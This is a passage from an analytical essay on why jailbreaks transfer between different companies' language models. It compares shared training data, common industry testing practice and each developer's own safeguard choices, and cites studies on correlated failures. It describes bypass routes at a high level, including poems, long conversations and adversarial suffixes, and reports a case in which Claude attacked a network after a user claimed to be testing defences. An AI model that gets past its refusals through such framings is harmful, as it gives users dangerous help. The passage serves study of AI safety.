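Some questions have an especially tempting wrong answer, which two models could both choose without sharing any data. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Their results also concern exam questions and résumé screening, and two models that make the same mistakes in an exam may still refuse very different requests.

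Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied whether separate decision-making systems fail the same people. They measured this with a ratio:

ratio = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' separate failure rates

Suppose two systems fail the same two people out of four. The observed rate of joint failure is 50%. If the failures were independent, the expected rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the ratio of observed to expected is 2. If each system failed a different pair, the ratio would be 0. Knight and Leveson's results give a comparable ratio of about ten for programs written by separate students.

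Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models on credit and census records. The models in some sets learned from the same records, while those in other sets learned from separate records drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, although in some comparisons the ratio stayed the same or fell. The models' individual error rates barely changed.

Sharing a pretrained model had a less consistent effect. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch on that collection failed together more than models built on one shared pretrained network. The researchers suspect that broad pretraining kept the pretrained models from learning quirks of the smaller collection. On text, joint failures depended on how researchers adapted the shared model, but a method that left 99.92% of its parameters unchanged produced about as many as one that could change all of them.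 Developers' choices after pretraining may therefore influence shared failures as much as the pretraining they have in common. None of these systems had refusals, so the findings apply to jailbreaks only by analogy.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) studied commercial systems in use and found that they also tend to fail the same people. Improvements to individual models mostly did not reduce the problem. Some of the cases were difficult for people too, but this explained only part of the pattern, so shared data or methods may be another cause.

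Companies also read each other's published methods and hire each other's staff. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Methods and habits could easily spread this way, but these studies don't measure how much that contributes to shared jailbreaks.

The most direct evidence comes from distillation experiments by Angell and colleagues, where attacks transferred better after one model had learned from another's harmless answers. Meade and colleagues, however, found large differences in resistance to attacks between models built on the same pretrained network. A proponent of the shared-inputs explanation could reply that safety data is also an input, and those models did not share it.

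If this explanation is right, exact transfer should be strongest between companies whose data or outputs overlap most, as with Vicuna and ChatGPT. Those companies' models should be about equally hard to break and weak on the same topics. Later versions should grow more alike as long as the companies keep training on the same material.

### The same deadlines, budgets and tests

Companies could also develop the same weakness separately because they work under similar pressures. Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar effect in hiring, where employers with the same needs or prejudices can all reject the same applicant even if they share no software. AI companies compete to release models quickly, have limited time and money for safety work, and often judge the results by the same well-known tests.

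Suppose three companies each release a model once it refuses 98% of 1,000 harmful test requests. The test contains 950 requests written in ordinary prose and 50 written in unusual styles. A model that refuses all the prose requests and 30 of the other 50 passes, with 980 refusals. All three companies could then release models that answer 40% of harmful requests written in unusual styles, without exchanging any data, code or staff. Knight and Leveson had guarded against a similar danger by giving each program its own acceptance tests.

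Poems and long conversations have jailbroken many companies' models, as one would expect if safety work concentrates on short prose exchanges. A New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express in 2026, also states that all the leading AI companies "use the same basic techniques" to build their guardrails. But these shared techniques could support the training explanation just as well.

A choice that makes sense for each company can have a bad collective result. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that when decision-makers such as employers all adopt the same screening algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unexpected happens. Similarly, one company may save effort by adopting a standard safety test, but if all companies do so, they may all miss the same problem.

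A weakness that rival companies' models share may come from an industry practice that each company could have changed, so sharing it does not clear any of them of responsibility. Even if transfer reveals a flaw in the training paradigm, it does not follow that the individual companies are not at fault.

This explanation lacks direct evidence. Companies rarely publish how much time and money they spent on a model's safety training, so outsiders can't check whether similar pressures led to similar gaps. Organisations in the same industry can also behave very differently. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which 21% of firms were responsible for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions.

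Shared pressures may determine which risks companies neglect, while each company's resources may determine how well it handles the rest. FAR.AI's leaderboard offers some support for this, since biology was the best-defended topic even on the two weaker services.

If industry practice is the main cause, attack techniques that the usual tests omit should work on most companies' models, though the exact wording of a prompt might not. The models should be weak on the same topics and take about the same effort to break. Companies should also fix a given weakness at about the same time, after a new test or a public scandal draws attention to it.

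### Each developer's own choices

The last explanation is that a model's vulnerability depends on how well its developer safeguards it. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI both attribute much of the resistance they measured to companies' safeguards. The main evidence is that the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak varies widely.

Companies sometimes choose to leave a gap open. According to The New York Times, the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. LayerX told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it could also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude has several layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others".

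The repair that Qi and colleagues published in 2024 took 256 safety examples on a small model, which suggests that some choices take little work. A large commercial model may need more examples, and its developer may worry about side effects, but the work required seems unlikely, on its own, to explain why refusals remain so shallow.

The careful developers did less well in a test on misinformation. In 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. According to The Indian Express, their misinformation prompts worked every time on models from Meta and DeepSeek, and more than 80% of the time on models from Google and OpenAI. The gap was therefore under 20 percentage points, far smaller than in many tests of other harmful requests. Perhaps none of the four developers had made misinformation a priority, or perhaps their choices matter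 less outside the few topics they guard most closely.

Another objection is that the money has mostly paid for filters around the models. All the companies may start with the same weakness and spend different amounts on covering it. Spending would then explain why one service is harder to break than another, but not why the underlying models are weak. However, training choices seem to have made a difference too. Claude 2 resisted the 2023 suffixes, apparently without a filter.

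If developers' choices are the main cause, the same attack text should work on some models but not others, because a careful company can block a text that still works elsewhere. The effort needed for a successful attack should differ widely between companies and, within one model, between topics its developer prioritised and those it did not. A new version could be much safer than the last, or less safe if the company changed its priorities. The shared weakness would not be inevitable, though it could persist until a company did enough to fix it.

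### The predictions side by side

| Explanation | Exact transfer | Common susceptibility | Spread in cost between developers | Differences between topics in one model | Change between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin layer of refusal | Frequent among models trained the usual way | Yes | Small | Small | Little until the recipe changes |
| Limit on any such model | No prediction | Always, while the behaviour remains possible | Any size | Any size | Costs may rise, but an attack remains |
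| Shared inputs | Strongest where data or outputs overlap | Yes, where companies share a gap | Small between companies with similar inputs | Possible, with the same weak topics at each company | Rivals' models grow more alike |
| Industry practice | Uncertain for exact text, likely for techniques | Yes, where the usual tests are thin | Small | Large, with the same weak topics everywhere | Companies close the same gaps together |
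| Developers' own choices | Patchy | Not inevitable | Large | Large, following each company's priorities | Sudden gains or losses |

A shared weakness is the least useful evidence for choosing between these explanations, because nearly all of them predict it. Differences in how much effort it takes to break each model are more useful, but only if testers can tell whether the model or its filters blocked an attack.

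Companies could make that distinction by running the same set of attacks on their models with the external safeguards switched off. If the models then took similar effort to break, the filters would explain most of the difference between them, but the weakness they share would remain unexplained. A large remaining difference would mean that the companies' training must differ in ways that affect how easily their models are broken. Separating the effects of shared inputs from those of industry practice would be harder, because it would require two developers that use the same safety tests but have little training data in common.
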